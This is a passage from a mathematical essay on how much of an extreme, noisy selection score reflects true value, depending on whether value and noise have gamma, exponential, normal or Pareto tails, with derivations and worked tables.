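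SD(V | U = t) = t·√(ab/(a + b + 1))/(a + b)

For large t, the threshold mean is close to (t + 1/λ)·a/(a + b). When a = b = 1, all of these reduce to the exponential results.

Suppose that the value is exponential with rate 1 and that the error is the sum of three independent exponential errors with rate 1, perhaps from three stages of review. Then a = 1 and b = 3, so on average only a quarter of any score is true value, even though both tails have the same exponential rate. Given a score of 20, the true value has an expected value of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.9.

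The difference comes from the polynomial factor in the noise's tail, which is (1 + x + x²/2)·e^(−x). The noise is 61 times as likely as the value to exceed 10, and 221 times as likely to exceed 20. This ratio grows polynomially without limit, but the value still makes up a quarter of the score.

Estimating the rate of each tail would therefore not be enough to predict the split. Iwashita and Klar (2023), in *A gamma tail statistic and its asymptotics*, note that the limiting failure rate, a standard measure of how fast a tail falls, is the same for all gamma variables with the same scale, whatever their shapes.

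Equal shapes give an even split on average, but the shape determines how even a typical split is. For a above 1, the Beta(a, a) density peaks at one half. For a below 1, it is highest near 0 and 1, so one source usually supplies most of the score. Asmussen and Lehtomaa (2017), in *Distinguishing Log-Concavity from Heavy Tails*, proposed measuring how uneven the split is by the average of |V − X|/U among high scores, for value and noise with the same distribution. Iwashita and Klar calculated this average for gamma variables, where it is the same at every cut-off. It is 0.246 for shape 5, 0.5 for exponentials and 0.798 for shape 1/5, which means that the larger part supplies, on average, 62%, 75% and 90% of the score.

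Non-polynomial factors can have a stronger effect. Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, compares two densities with exponential rate 1, proportional to e^(−x+√x) and e^(−x−√x). If value and noise both have the first density, nearly every high score splits almost evenly between them. If both have the second, one of them supplies nearly the whole score, as with Pareto tails, even though the second density has the thinner tail. In both cases, the expected true value given a score of t is t/2, because value and noise are interchangeable.

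If the value instead has the second density and the noise the first, the conditional density of the value is proportional to e^(−√v)·e^(√(t−v)). When t is large, the second factor is nearly constant over the range of v where the first is appreciable, so the conditional density approaches one proportional to e^(−√v), which has mean 6. The expected value rises from 0.65 without selection to a limit of 6, but its share of the score goes to zero, so equal rates can leave almost no recovery at very high scores.

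### Lukacs's theorem

When value V and noise X are independent gamma variables with the same rate, the proportion of a candidate's score that is real is independent of the score. Lukacs (1955), in *A Characterization of the Gamma Distribution*, proved that if V and X are independent, positive and not constant, V/X is independent of V + X only when both are gamma variables with the same rate. Marsaglia (1989), in *The X + Y, X/Y Characterization of the Gamma Distribution*, removed the assumption that they are positive and showed that the only new case is the mirror image, where −V and −X are gamma variables. The Laplace pair illustrates the theorem. Its expected share is one half at every positive score, but the distribution of the share still depends on the score, because the chance of a share outside the range from 0 to 1 falls as the score rises.

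A constant expected share is a weaker property, because any two independent variables with the same distribution and a finite mean have m(t) = t/2. *An extension of Lukacs's result* (1971) shows that non-negative variables must both be gamma with the same rate if, given a score of t, the mean of V is proportional to t and the mean of V² is proportional to t². So when value and noise are positive, only the gamma family has both a fixed expected share and a spread exactly proportional to the score. *A Constant Regression Characterization of the Gamma Law* (Wesolowski, 1990) shows that positive variables with the same distribution must also be gamma if the expected ratio V/X is the same at every score.

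### Sums of gamma pieces

Insurance losses often consist of several claims, and the number of claims is random. In *Ultimate Behavior of Conditional Mean Risk Sharing for Independent Compound Panjer-Katz Sums*, Denuit and Robert (2020) study how participants with gamma-distributed claim sizes share a very large total loss. An earlier numerical example by Denuit had suggested that each participant's share approaches a fixed positive proportion of the total. Denuit and Robert prove that this can fail, because one participant's loss may dominate the total.

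The value is a sum of gamma pieces with shape a, the noise is a sum of gamma pieces with shape b, and all the pieces have the same rate λ. If the value always has n pieces and the noise always has k, the value and noise are gamma variables with shapes na and kb, and the value's share is na/(na + kb) at every score.

Now suppose that each of these pieces is present only with some probability, independently of the others. Denuit and Robert show that the share still has the same limit. The probabilities don't affect the limit because each additional piece multiplies the density at t by a power of t, so a very high score almost certainly includes every possible piece.

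This limit can be a poor guide to real scores. Suppose that 99% of proposals are worthless, that the other 1% have exponential quality with rate 1, and that the error is always exponential with rate 1. The recovered fraction still tends to one half as the score grows, but it gets close only at scores no funder will ever see. Given a score of t, the odds that the proposal is worth anything are 0.01t to 0.99, so at a score of 10 the expected quality is 0.46, not the 5 that the limit would suggest. The odds become even at a score of 99, where the recovered fraction is only a quarter, and fewer than one proposal in 10^42 scores that high.

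If the numbers of pieces follow Poisson distributions, which have no maximum, the shape of the pieces matters more. When a = b, the value's share at every positive score is exactly its expected number of pieces divided by the total expected number in value and noise. When a and b differ, the share of the source with the larger shape tends to 1 as the score grows, even if that source has far fewer pieces on average. Denuit and Robert's proof uses the fact that a Poisson sum of pieces with shape a has a tail like e^(−λx) multiplied by a factor that grows roughly like e^(c·x^(a/(1+a))), where c is a constant. The exponent in this factor grows like √x for shape 1 and like x^(2/3) for shape 2, and the faster growth eventually outweighs any difference in the number of pieces. If the value has shape 1 and the noise shape 2, setting the slopes of the two log-densities equal shows that the expected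 value grows without limit, like t^(2/3), while its share of the score tends to zero.

If the number of exponential pieces in a sum is random and has an exponential tail, the sum can have a different rate from the pieces. When the number of pieces is geometric with mean n, starting from one, and each piece is exponential with rate λ, the total is exponential with rate λ/n. Suppose the value has two such pieces on average and the noise has three. Then the value has rate λ/2 and the noise has rate λ/3, so the exponential factors no longer cancel, even though every piece has the same rate.

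## Exponential tails with unequal rates

When value and noise are exponential with different rates, the expected size of the one with the thinner tail levels off as the score rises. If that is the value, the expected true value stops increasing. If it is the noise, the expected true value keeps rising with the score and settles at a constant distance below it.

Let V have the density λe^(−λv) and X the density μe^(−μx), both for positive arguments. (From here on, μ is the rate of the noise, not the mean of V.) For a score of t and a value v between 0 and t,

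f_V(v)·f_X(t − v) = λμ·e^(−μt)·e^(−(λ−μ)v)

Only the last factor contains v. Write δ = λ − μ. Given the score, the value has an exponential density with rate δ, cut off at t. If δ is negative, the density rises with v and is highest at v = t. The mean is

m(t) = 1/δ − t/(e^(δt) − 1)

As δ approaches 0, the density becomes uniform and m(t) approaches t/2, the result for equal rates.

### A ceiling or a constant gap

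If λ is greater than μ, the value has the thinner tail. The second term vanishes as t grows, and m(t) approaches 1/(λ − μ). The ordinary mean is 1/λ, so selection multiplies the expected value by no more than λ/(λ − μ). That factor is 2 when the value's rate is twice the noise's, and 1.11 when it is ten times the noise's. In the example of exponential pieces with rate 1, where the value has two pieces on average and the noise has three, λ is 1/2 and μ is 1/3, so selection can raise the expected value from 2 to at most 6.

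If μ is greater than λ, the noise has the thinner tail, and the same formula becomes

m(t) = t − 1/(μ − λ) + t/(e^((μ−λ)t) − 1)

As t grows, the last term vanishes and m(t) approaches t − 1/(μ − λ). The recovered share is 1, but recovery isn't full because the expected noise approaches 1/(μ − λ), which is more than its ordinary mean of 1/μ.

Take rates of 2 and 1. If the value has rate 2 and the noise rate 1, m(t) = 1 − t/(e^t − 1). If the rates are the other way round, m(t) = t − 1 + t/(e^t − 1). The distribution of the score is the same in both cases, with P(U ≥ t) = 2e^(−t) − e^(−2t). Averaging m over the accepted scores gives the threshold means:

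M(t) = 1 − (t + 1/2)/(2e^t − 1) for λ = 2, μ = 1

M(t) = t + (t + 1)/(2e^t − 1) for λ = 1, μ = 2

| t | Chance of scoring at least t | m(t), λ = 2, μ = 1 | M(t), λ = 2, μ = 1 | m(t), λ = 1, μ = 2 | M(t), λ = 1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 1 in 74 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.03 | 5.02 |
| 10 | 1 in 11,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

With λ = 2 and μ = 1, the funder gains almost nothing by raising the cut-off from 5 to 10, although it rejects more than 99% of the proposals it would have accepted at 5.

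Accepted scores exceed a high cut-off t by about 1/λ on average, and their expected noise is about 1/(μ − λ). The average true value of accepted candidates, M(t), therefore exceeds the cut-off by an amount that approaches 1/λ − 1/(μ − λ), which is positive only if μ is more than twice λ. With λ = 1 and μ = 2, both terms happen to equal 1, so the average true value is almost exactly the cut-off.

### Rates that are almost equal

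These limits can be far above the ordinary mean. If λ = 1.1 and μ = 1, the ceiling is 1/(1.1 − 1) = 10, eleven times the mean of 0.91.

| Score | Chance of scoring at least this | Expected value | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 30 | 2.29 | 46% |
| 10 | 1 in 3,000 | 4.18 | 42% |
| 16 | 1 in 990,000 | 5.95 | 37% |
| 20 | 1 in 50 million | 6.87 | 34% |
| 100 | 1 in 2.4 × 10^42 | 10.00 | 10% |

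The best of a million proposals would score about 16, and its expected value would be well below the ceiling. For scores t much smaller than 1/δ, the expected value is close to t/2 − δt²/12, so the score splits almost evenly between value and noise. The expected value approaches the ceiling only when the score is several times 1/δ.

Swapping the two rates gives an expected value of 2.71 at a score of 5 and 90 at a score of 100. Which tail is thinner makes little difference to the expected value at 5 but changes it by 80 at 100. It is also hard to tell which tail is thinner, because even with direct measurements of values and errors, it would take about 900 of each for the difference between the estimated rates to be twice its standard error. For scores that people actually see, the exact formula is a better guide than either limit, and its result barely changes if the estimate of δ has the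 wrong sign.

### The tilted mean

The ceiling doesn't require the value to be exponential. Suppose the noise has an exponential tail with rate μ, meaning that f_X(t − v)/f_X(t) approaches e^(μv) for every fixed v as t grows. Asmussen and colleagues use a broader condition, that P(X > x + e(x)·y) is close to P(X > x)·e^(−y) for some positive function e(x). An exponential tail is the case where e(x) is the constant 1/μ.

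Divide the numerator and the denominator of m(t) by f_X(t):

m(t) = ∫ v·f_V(v)·[f_X(t − v)/f_X(t)] dv / ∫ f_V(v)·[f_X(t − v)/f_X(t)] dv

Each bracket approaches e^(μv), so

m(t) → E[V·e^(μV)] / E[e^(μV)]

This is the tilted mean, the mean of V after its density is multiplied by e^(μv) and renormalised. The tilt arises because a candidate whose value is one unit higher needs an error one unit smaller to reach the same score, and far out in an exponential tail that smaller error is e^μ times as likely.

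Taking the limit inside the integrals requires V to have a sufficiently thin tail. A bounded noise density and a finite E[e^(sV)] for some s above μ are enough. If the noise is exactly exponential, the conditional density of V is the tilted density cut off at t, even at moderate scores. Raising t then only adds larger values to the average, so m(t) never decreases as it approaches its ceiling.

The threshold mean has the same limit, because P(X ≥ t − v)/P(X ≥ t) also approaches e^(μv). The denominator E[e^(μV)] is the factor by which adding V to the noise raises the chance of a very high score. For λ = 2 and μ = 1 this factor is 2, which matches the leading term 2e^(−t) in the chance of a high score. Engelke, Opitz and Wadsworth (2018), in *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions*, derive this kind of result from Breiman's lemma. The lemma states that if X and Y are independent,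 X has a Pareto tail with index α, and Y is positive with a thinner tail, then P(XY > x) is close to E[Y^α]·P(X > x) for large x. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the Pareto tail into an exponential one.

The tilted mean of V is the derivative of log E[e^(sV)] with respect to s, evaluated at s = μ. *Asymptotic distribution of independent random vectors given their sum* (2017) also states this standard fact for vectors.

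| Distribution of V | log E[e^(sV)] | Ordinary mean | Tilted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, rate λ | −log(1 − s/λ) | 1/λ | 1/(λ − μ) |
| Gamma, shape a, rate λ | −a·log(1 − s/λ) | a/λ | a/(λ − μ) |
| Laplace, rate λ | −log(1 − s²/λ²) | 0 | 2μ/(λ² − μ²) |
| Normal, mean 0, variance σ² | σ²s²/2 | 0 | μσ² |

The first three rows require λ > μ. The exponential row agrees with the direct calculation. With rates of 2 and 1, the Laplace ceiling is 0.67 rather than 1, because tilting makes negative values rarer but doesn't remove them.

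The normal row has no such restriction, since a normal tail is thinner than every exponential tail. Suppose quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and errors are exponential with rate 3, so their standard deviation is a third of the quality's. The expected quality can never exceed 3, whatever the score. About one proposal in 37,000 scores above 5, and a proposal that scores exactly 5 has an expected quality of 2.94, so higher scores add almost nothing. If the errors were normal with the same mean and standard deviation, the expected quality at a score of 5 would be 4.2 and would keep rising with the score.

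Polynomial factors matter less here than when the rates are equal. A polynomial factor in the value's density changes the height of the ceiling (see the gamma row), but one in the noise's density only affects how fast m(t) approaches it. For example, if the value has rate 2 and the noise is the sum of three exponential errors with rate 1, the ceiling is 1, the same as for a single error, but the expected value is still only 0.90 at a score of 20.

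The rule can apply even when the value and the noise have the same exponential rate, provided the value's tail is thin enough. Lehtomaa's value density, proportional to e^(−v−√v), has rate 1. Tilting it at rate 1 gives a density proportional to e^(−√v), whose mean is 6. This is the limit found earlier for this value density with Lehtomaa's thicker-tailed noise.

For a value with a very thin tail, such as a normal one, the tilted mean increases with μ. As μ approaches 0, it approaches E[V], the same limit as under heavy-tailed noise. As μ grows, it approaches the largest value V can take, or grows without limit if V has no upper bound. The noise rate μ therefore determines where the plateau lies between the outcomes of Kwa and colleagues' two theorems.

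### A value that cannot exceed 1

The example of a uniform value and exponential noise, which is Theorem 1 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, is a special case of the rule. With μ as the rate of the error, they show that once the cut-off is 1 or higher, the expected value of the accepted candidates is

M(t) = (μe^μ − e^μ + 1) / (μ(e^μ − 1))

This is the mean of an exponentially tilted uniform variable, ∫ v·e^(μv) dv / ∫ e^(μv) dv, where both integrals run from 0 to 1. It is close to 1 − 1/μ when μ is large, and it falls to 1/2 as μ approaches 0.

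The plateau begins early. The fraction of candidates who score at least 1 is (1 − e^(−μ))/μ, and being more selective than that achieves nothing:

| Rate of the error | Plateau begins when accepting | Expected value on the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the top 63% | 0.58 |
| 10 | the top 10% | 0.90 |
| 100 | the top 1% | 0.99 |

The correlation between value and score on the plateau is exactly zero, whereas for two normal variables it only tends to zero. An accepted candidate's score exceeds the cut-off by 1/μ on average whatever the candidate's true value, so a higher score among accepted candidates does not indicate a better candidate.

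El-Mhamdi and Hoang also state the theorem in terms of ε, the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the value, but their conversion, μ = 1/(ε√12), inverts the factor √12. A uniform variable on this interval has variance 1/12, so the correct relation is μ = √12/ε. For small ε, the plateau is therefore near 1 − ε/√12, not 1 − ε√12. At ε = 1/256, the ratio in their plot, the plateau is 0.999 rather than 0.986. Their formula in terms of the rate is correct.

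### Exponential value, normal noise

Now swap the roles, so that the value has an exponential tail with rate λ and the noise is thinner. By symmetry, the expected noise settles at its own tilted mean, E[X·e^(λX)]/E[e^(λX)]. For normal noise with mean 0 and variance τ², this is λτ², and therefore

m(t) ≈ t − λτ²

If V is exactly exponential, its conditional density given a score of t is normal with mean t − λτ² and variance τ², cut off below zero. With λ = τ = 1, the expected value of V is 0.80 at a score of 1, 2.06 at a score of 3 and 4.00 at a score of 5.

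The deduction from a high score grows with the square of the noise's standard deviation. It is 1 for precise trials, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and 9 for noisy trials, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. To match a precise trial that scores 5, a noisy trial must score about 12. But the deduction doesn't grow with the score, so at a score of 100 the expected values are 99 and 91. When quality was normal, the expected value for the same noisy trials was only a tenth of any score.

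Biologists use this model to clean up microarray data, in which the brightness of a spot indicates the amount of some genetic material. *Preprocessing differential methylation hybridization microarray data* describes the "normexp" correction, which treats the true signal as exponential and the background as normal, and estimates the signal by its conditional mean given the observed brightness.

Some arrays, such as Illumina's BeadArrays, also let researchers measure the noise by itself, using negative probes that should match nothing in the sample. In *Generalization of the normal-exponential model*, the brightness of these probes was essentially normal but had a slightly heavier right tail, perhaps because some badly designed probes picked up material from the sample. If that tail eventually fell exponentially at a rate below the signal's rate λ, extreme brightness would come mostly from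 noise, and the expected signal would level off instead of rising with the brightness.

### Tweedie's formula

The gap λτ² also follows from the distribution of the scores alone. With normal noise of variance τ², the density of the score is

f_U(t) = ∫ f_V(v)·φ_τ(t − v) dv

where φ_τ is the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Its derivative is φ_τ′(x) = −(x/τ²)·φ_τ(x). Differentiating under the integral gives

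f_U′(t) = −(1/τ²)·∫ (t − v)·f_V(v)·φ_τ(t − v) dv = −(1/τ²)·(t − m(t))·f_U(t)

and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

m(t) = t + τ²·(d/dt) log f_U(t)

The correction is the noise variance times the slope of the log density of scores. If V has an exponential tail with rate λ, so does U, because adding normal noise multiplies the tail by a constant. The slope therefore tends to −λ, so m(t) again approaches t − λτ².

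The name comes from Robbins, who credited Tweedie in 1956, but *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* (2025) notes that Dyson published the correction in 1926.

The slope depends on the tail of V. If V is normal with variance σ², the slope is −(t − E[V])/(σ² + τ²), which keeps getting steeper as t grows and produces the fixed fraction. If V has a Pareto tail with index α, the slope is close to −(α + 1)/t, so the correction fades to zero. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) draws the same distinctions between priors. Heavy-tailed priors barely shrink extreme observations, normal priors shrink them by an unbounded amount, and a double-exponential (Laplace) prior shrinks them by a bounded amount that doesn't vanish.

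The formula requires the noise variance and the density of scores, but not the distribution of the true values. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (Efron, 2011) proposed it as a correction for the largest of many estimates, which are likely to be too high. Geneticists have the same problem when they test many variants and report those with the strongest apparent effects. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a method that estimates the log density from all the test statistics in a study, then adds the slope at each statistic to that statistic.

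The slope is hardest to estimate among the highest scores, where there are few data. An exponential tail has a constant slope, so scores from lower in the tail also help estimate it. With k scores in the exponential part of the tail, the estimated rate has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, so 100 scores determine the gap to within about 10%. But if the tail is heavier than exponential and its slope flattens further out, the estimate will subtract too much from the highest scores.

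*An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) stresses that the formula is an identity when the true values have a genuine probability distribution. A curve fitted to scores may not correspond to any such distribution, but its curvature provides a check. The derivative of m(t) is Var(V | U = t)/τ², which cannot be negative, so the second derivative of log f_U cannot be below −1/τ². Cunningham lists a second derivative below that level as the case in which a higher score is bad news about the value, but this cannot occur with independent normal noise of known variance. If a fitted curve bends that sharply, the fit, the assumed variance or the model is wrong. log f_U can, however, curve upwards, and where it does, a higher score lowers the expected noise.

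### Is the gap a flaw?

Statisticians often treat the constant gap as a defect of the Laplace prior. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) calculates that as the true value grows, the mean squared error of the estimate approaches τ² + λ²τ⁴, compared with τ² for the raw score. *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (2015) reports a simulation in which one observation was 10 and the others were standard normal. The Laplace prior gave a poor estimate of the largest true value because it shrank the outlier too much.

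These criticisms average over the errors at a fixed true value, not over the true values that could have produced a fixed score. If true values have an exponential tail with rate λ, subtracting λτ² from a high score is correct on average. But if the Laplace prior is just a convenient default and the outlier comes from a heavier-tailed population, the deduction is too large. The criticisms therefore apply to assuming an exponential tail without evidence.

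*Bayesian Estimation of the Normal Location Model* (De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi, 2025) gives a general version of the result for noise with variance 1 and symmetric priors whose density never increases with distance from zero. If the slope of −log f_V tends to a finite constant, the gap t − m(t) tends to the same constant. De Luca and coauthors choose priors that make a true value equally likely to be within 1 of zero or further away. For a Laplace prior this requires a rate of log 2, so the gap tends to about 0.69.

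They call a prior robust if its gap tends to zero. One of their robust priors has a density proportional to |v|^(−(1−b))·e^(−c|v|^b), with b = 0.8876 and c = log 2. Its tail is only slightly heavier than exponential, and the gap closes very slowly. By Tweedie's formula, the gap is about 0.49 at a score of 10, 0.37 at a score of 100 and 0.13 at a score of one million. Unlike the Laplace prior, this prior gives full recovery in the limit, but at a score of 10 their expected values differ by only 0.2.

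## Pareto tails with the same index

If value and noise both have Pareto tails with index α, the recovered share is again a fixed fraction, which depends on the heights of the two tails. Unlike in the normal case, though, a huge score almost always consists of one huge component and one ordinary one. The expected true value therefore averages over candidates whose value is nearly the whole score and candidates whose value is ordinary.

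Let P(V > x) ≈ c_V·x^(−α) and P(X > x) ≈ c_X·x^(−α) for large x. Given a huge score, the value is the huge component with probability

p = c_V/(c_V + c_X)

and m(t)/t tends to p. Denuit and Robert prove the same rule for any number of sources: the share of each is its tail constant divided by the sum of all the tail constants. Because the powers of x cancel, only the relative frequency of extreme values and extreme errors matters. If errors are eight times as likely as values to exceed any given high level, then on average one ninth of a huge score is real.

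### Cutting the integral

Suppose that value and noise are positive, with densities f_V(x) ≈ αc_V·x^(−α−1) and f_X(x) ≈ αc_X·x^(−α−1) for large x. For a small fraction ε, we split both integrals in the ratio that defines m(t) at v = εt and v = (1 − ε)t.

When the value is below εt, the error makes up nearly the whole score. A Pareto tail is so flat far out that the ratio f_X(t − v)/f_X(t) is close to 1 for any ordinary value v, so the value keeps its prior distribution. With exponential noise, this ratio tended to e^(μv), which tilted the distribution towards larger values. Values below εt contribute about E[V]·f_X(t) to the numerator and f_X(t) to the denominator.

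In the middle range, value and error are both at least εt, so each density is at most a constant times t^(−α−1). The range is shorter than t, so it contributes at most a constant times t^(−2α−1) to the denominator. That is smaller than f_X(t) by a factor of order t^(−α), because value and error must both be large instead of just one of them. The same factor makes the middle range negligible in the numerator.

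When the value is above (1 − ε)t, the error is the ordinary component. This range contributes about t·f_V(t) to the numerator and f_V(t) to the denominator. Adding the ranges gives

m(t) ≈ ( t·f_V(t) + E[V]·f_X(t) ) / ( f_V(t) + f_X(t) )

Dividing by t removes the second term of the numerator in the limit and leaves f_V(t)/(f_V(t) + f_X(t)), which tends to p.

A general theorem covers the denominator. In *Regularly Varying Probability Densities*, Bingham, Goldie and Omey (2006) proved that the density of a sum approaches the sum of the two densities whenever both are regularly varying, meaning that each is a power of x multiplied by a factor that changes more slowly than any power. Their proof splits the integral at t/2, and the theorem allows negative values and requires no finite moments. Denuit and colleagues also apply the theorem to the numerator. They multiply the density of V by v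 and renormalize it to get the density of a "size-biased" value, so m(t) becomes E[V] times a ratio of two densities of sums.

*Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables* (Armendáriz and Loulakis, 2009) studies a fixed number of independent variables with the same heavy-tailed distribution and a very large sum. In the limit, all of them except the largest are ordinary, in the sense that they behave as if nobody had selected on the sum.

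Bayesian statisticians have a related rule for conflicting sources of information. O'Hagan defines a density's credence as the power with which its tail falls, and Bingham and colleagues recount that the centre of the source with the higher credence dominates. When the indices are equal, neither source dominates, and the true value may lie either in the ordinary range or near the observed score, with probabilities that approach 1 − p and p as the score becomes more extreme.

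### How the scales enter

Suppose that value and noise have the same distribution except for their scales, s_V and s_X. Stretching a variable by a factor s multiplies its tail constant by s^α, because P(sZ > x) = P(Z > x/s) ≈ c·s^α·x^(−α). The recovered share is therefore

p = s_V^α / (s_V^α + s_X^α)

The normal formula has squares where the Pareto formula has the power α, so the two agree at α = 2, although Pareto variables with that index have infinite variance.

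| Tail index α | Value's share, noise twice as wide | Value's share, noise 10% wider |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.13 |

The share of an extreme score that is real becomes more sensitive to scale as Pareto tails get thinner, but less sensitive as tails already thinner than exponential get thinner still. So if we know only that the noise is twice as wide as the value, we can say little about how large that share is.

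Adding more sources of error reduces the share less than widening a single one. If the noise is the sum of three independent errors, each with the same tail as the value, its tail constant is 3c_V and the share is 1/4. If the noise is a single error three times as wide as the value, with α = 3, its tail constant is 27c_V and the share is 1/28.

Denuit and Robert also allow the number of pieces in each sum to be random, provided that the probability of a large number of pieces falls at least exponentially fast. The tail constant of a sum is then the expected number of pieces times the constant of a single piece. In the earlier example, where 99% of proposals were worthless and the rest had exponential quality, the limiting share was still one half. If those qualities and the errors are instead Pareto with equal tails, the share is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, because a huge Pareto sum needs only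 one huge piece, and only 1% of proposals have a quality piece that could be it.

### The constant term

The split p·t ignores the ordinary component, which matters at realistic scores. Proposition 4.9 of Denuit and colleagues supplies the next term. Their index is α + 1 here, and their constant c is the ratio of the two densities, c_V/c_X, so their factor c/(1 + c) is p. In the present notation, their result is

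m(t) ≈ p·t − p·E[X] + (1 − p)·E[V] + (α + 1)·p(1 − p)·(E[X] − E[V])

with an error that vanishes as t grows.

The second and third terms account for the ordinary component. With probability p, the value is the huge component. It then equals the score minus an ordinary error, so it averages t − E[X]. With probability 1 − p, the error is the huge component, and the value averages E[V].

The last term corrects the probability that the value is the huge component. A huge value only has to reach about t − E[X], since an ordinary error supplies the rest, and the density there is higher than at t by a factor of about 1 + (α + 1)E[X]/t. The corresponding factor for a huge error is 1 + (α + 1)E[V]/t. If errors are larger than values on average, the first factor is larger, and the chance that the value is the huge component exceeds p by about (α + 1)p(1 − p)(E[X] − E[V])/t. This excess shrinks as t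 grows, but it multiplies a value of about t, so the resulting term is constant.

Denuit and colleagues prove the formula for α above 2, where value and noise both have finite variance. They also require smooth densities: reducing a large argument by a small fraction x must raise the density by a fraction close to (α + 1)x. This condition goes back to *Asymptotic expansions of convolutions of regularly varying distributions* (Barbe and McCormick, 2005), which used a mild regularity condition to obtain second-order approximations for the tails of sums. For exact power laws, the calculation above gives the same constant whenever α is above 1, but for α between 1 and 2 the remaining error shrinks only like t^(1−α). At α = 1.2, the score must grow 100,000-fold to reduce that error to a tenth of its size.

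The proposition also needs the ratio of the two densities to approach c faster than 1/t. Otherwise, the difference between the ratio and c is multiplied by t and changes the constant. The proof misses this because it treats the ratio as exactly c, while the proposition only requires the ratio to approach c. Shifted Pareto variables with P(V > x) = (1 + x/s_V)^(−α) and different scales have this problem, and the correct formula for them has an extra term, (α + 1)·p(1 − p)·(s_X − s_V).

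The numerical example in Denuit and colleagues avoids the problem because its density ratio approaches the limit like t^(−3). The tail index is 6 and the noise is twice as wide as the value, so p is 1/65 and the formula gives m(t) ≈ t/65 + 0.85. The constant 0.85 exceeds t/65 until the score reaches about 56. Scores that high occur about once in 400 million draws, so the limiting share has almost no practical use for this pair.

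### A noise scale of 2

Suppose the quality of a funder's proposals follows a Pareto distribution with index 3 and scale 1, so P(V > x) = x^(−3) for x above 1. The errors have the same index but scale 2, so P(X > x) = 8x^(−3) for x above 2. The tail constants are 1 and 8, so p = 1/(1 + 8) = 1/9. For normal variables with the same ratio of scales, the share would be 1/5.

The means are 1.5 and 3. The three corrections are −0.33 for the ordinary error, +1.33 for the ordinary value and +0.59 for the adjusted probability, so

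m(t) ≈ t/9 + 1.59

At a score of 100 this gives 12.7. The table shows exact values, from integrating the densities.

| t | Chance of scoring at least t | Expected value at exactly t | Share of the score | Expected value at t or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 62 | 2.70 | 27% | 3.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 670 | 3.94 | 20% | 4.94 |
| 100 | 1 in 106,000 | 12.7 | 12.7% | 18.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 111 million | 112.7 | 11.3% | 168.2 |

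Among 2,000 proposals, the funder should expect about three scores above 20. At a score of 20, the share is still nearly twice its limit, but the two-term formula is already close, giving 3.81 compared with the exact value of 3.94.

The same example confirms the extra term for shifted variables. Subtracting 1 from every value and 2 from every error makes both start at zero. A shifted score of t corresponds to an original score of t + 3, so the expected shifted value is (t + 3)/9 + 1.59 − 1, or t/9 + 0.93. Applying Proposition 4.9 to the shifted means without the extra term gives a constant of 0.53, and the extra term adds the remaining 0.40.

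### Accepting everything above a cut-off

For normal variables the average accepted score barely exceeds a high cut-off, and for exponential variables it exceeds the cut-off by a fixed amount. With Pareto tails, the excess grows in proportion to the cut-off. Armendáriz and Loulakis show that when a sum exceeds a large x, its largest term exceeds x by a factor R with P(R > r) = r^(−α) in the limit. The mean of R is α/(α − 1), and therefore

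M(t)/t → p·α/(α − 1)

With α = 3 and p = 1/9 this is 1/6. The next term in the example is a constant, so M(t) ≈ t/6 + 1.5, which agrees with the last column of the table.

When α is close to 1, the factor α/(α − 1) is large, and the average true value of the accepted candidates can exceed the cut-off. This happens at high cut-offs when p exceeds 1 − 1/α. For example, if α = 1.5 and p = 1/2, M(t) is about 1.5t. Half of the accepted candidates have ordinary values, but a few enormous values raise the average.

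When α ≤ 1, the expected value is infinite even before selection, and M(t) is infinite at every cut-off, so average value cannot be used to compare cut-offs or other selection rules. The conditional mean m(t) is still finite, because a positive value cannot exceed the score, and m(t)/t still tends to p. The argument by ranges needs only one change, because the average of values below εt now grows with t. It grows only like t^(1−α), or like log t when α = 1, so it is still negligible compared with t. A correction that grows at this rate replaces the constant term. With such tails, one can still ask how likely a given high score is to come from a large true value rather than from noise.

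Thresholds require weaker assumptions than exact scores. The limit for M(t) requires only that the tails behave like power laws, while the limit for m(t) requires this of the densities too. Armendáriz and Loulakis construct a distribution whose tail behaves like a power law but whose density does not. They divide the line into intervals whose lengths grow but become an ever smaller fraction of their distance from zero, and move the Pareto probability of each interval into its first part. This leaves gaps in the density but hardly changes the tail.

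Suppose the value has this distribution, with all its probability in the first half of each interval, and the noise is an ordinary Pareto variable with the same tail constant. A very high score in a first half is mostly true value with probability 2/3, because the value's density there is double the noise's. A score well inside a second half is almost certainly mostly error, because the value cannot fall near it. The share m(t)/t therefore keeps moving between about 2/3 and 0, while M(t)/t converges to half of α/(α − 1), as it would without the gaps.

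### A correlation that does not vanish

When value and noise are both Pareto with the same index above 2, the correlation between value and score among accepted candidates tends to a constant strictly between 0 and 1 as the cut-off rises. When both are normal or both are exponential, this correlation tends to zero.

At a high cut-off t, an accepted score is about t·R, with R as above. The value is also about t·R with probability p, and is otherwise negligible compared with t. Whether the value is the huge component doesn't depend on R, because p is the same at every very high score. The first two moments of R are

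E[R] = α/(α − 1), E[R²] = α/(α − 2)

The covariance of value and score is then p·t²·Var(R), and the variance of the value is t²·(p·E[R²] − p²·E[R]²). The factor t² cancels from the correlation, which leaves

correlation → √( p / ( p + (1 − p)(α − 1)² ) )

With α = 3 and p = 1/2, the limit is √0.2, or about 0.45. For the funder with a noise scale of 2, p is 1/9 and the limit falls to 0.17.

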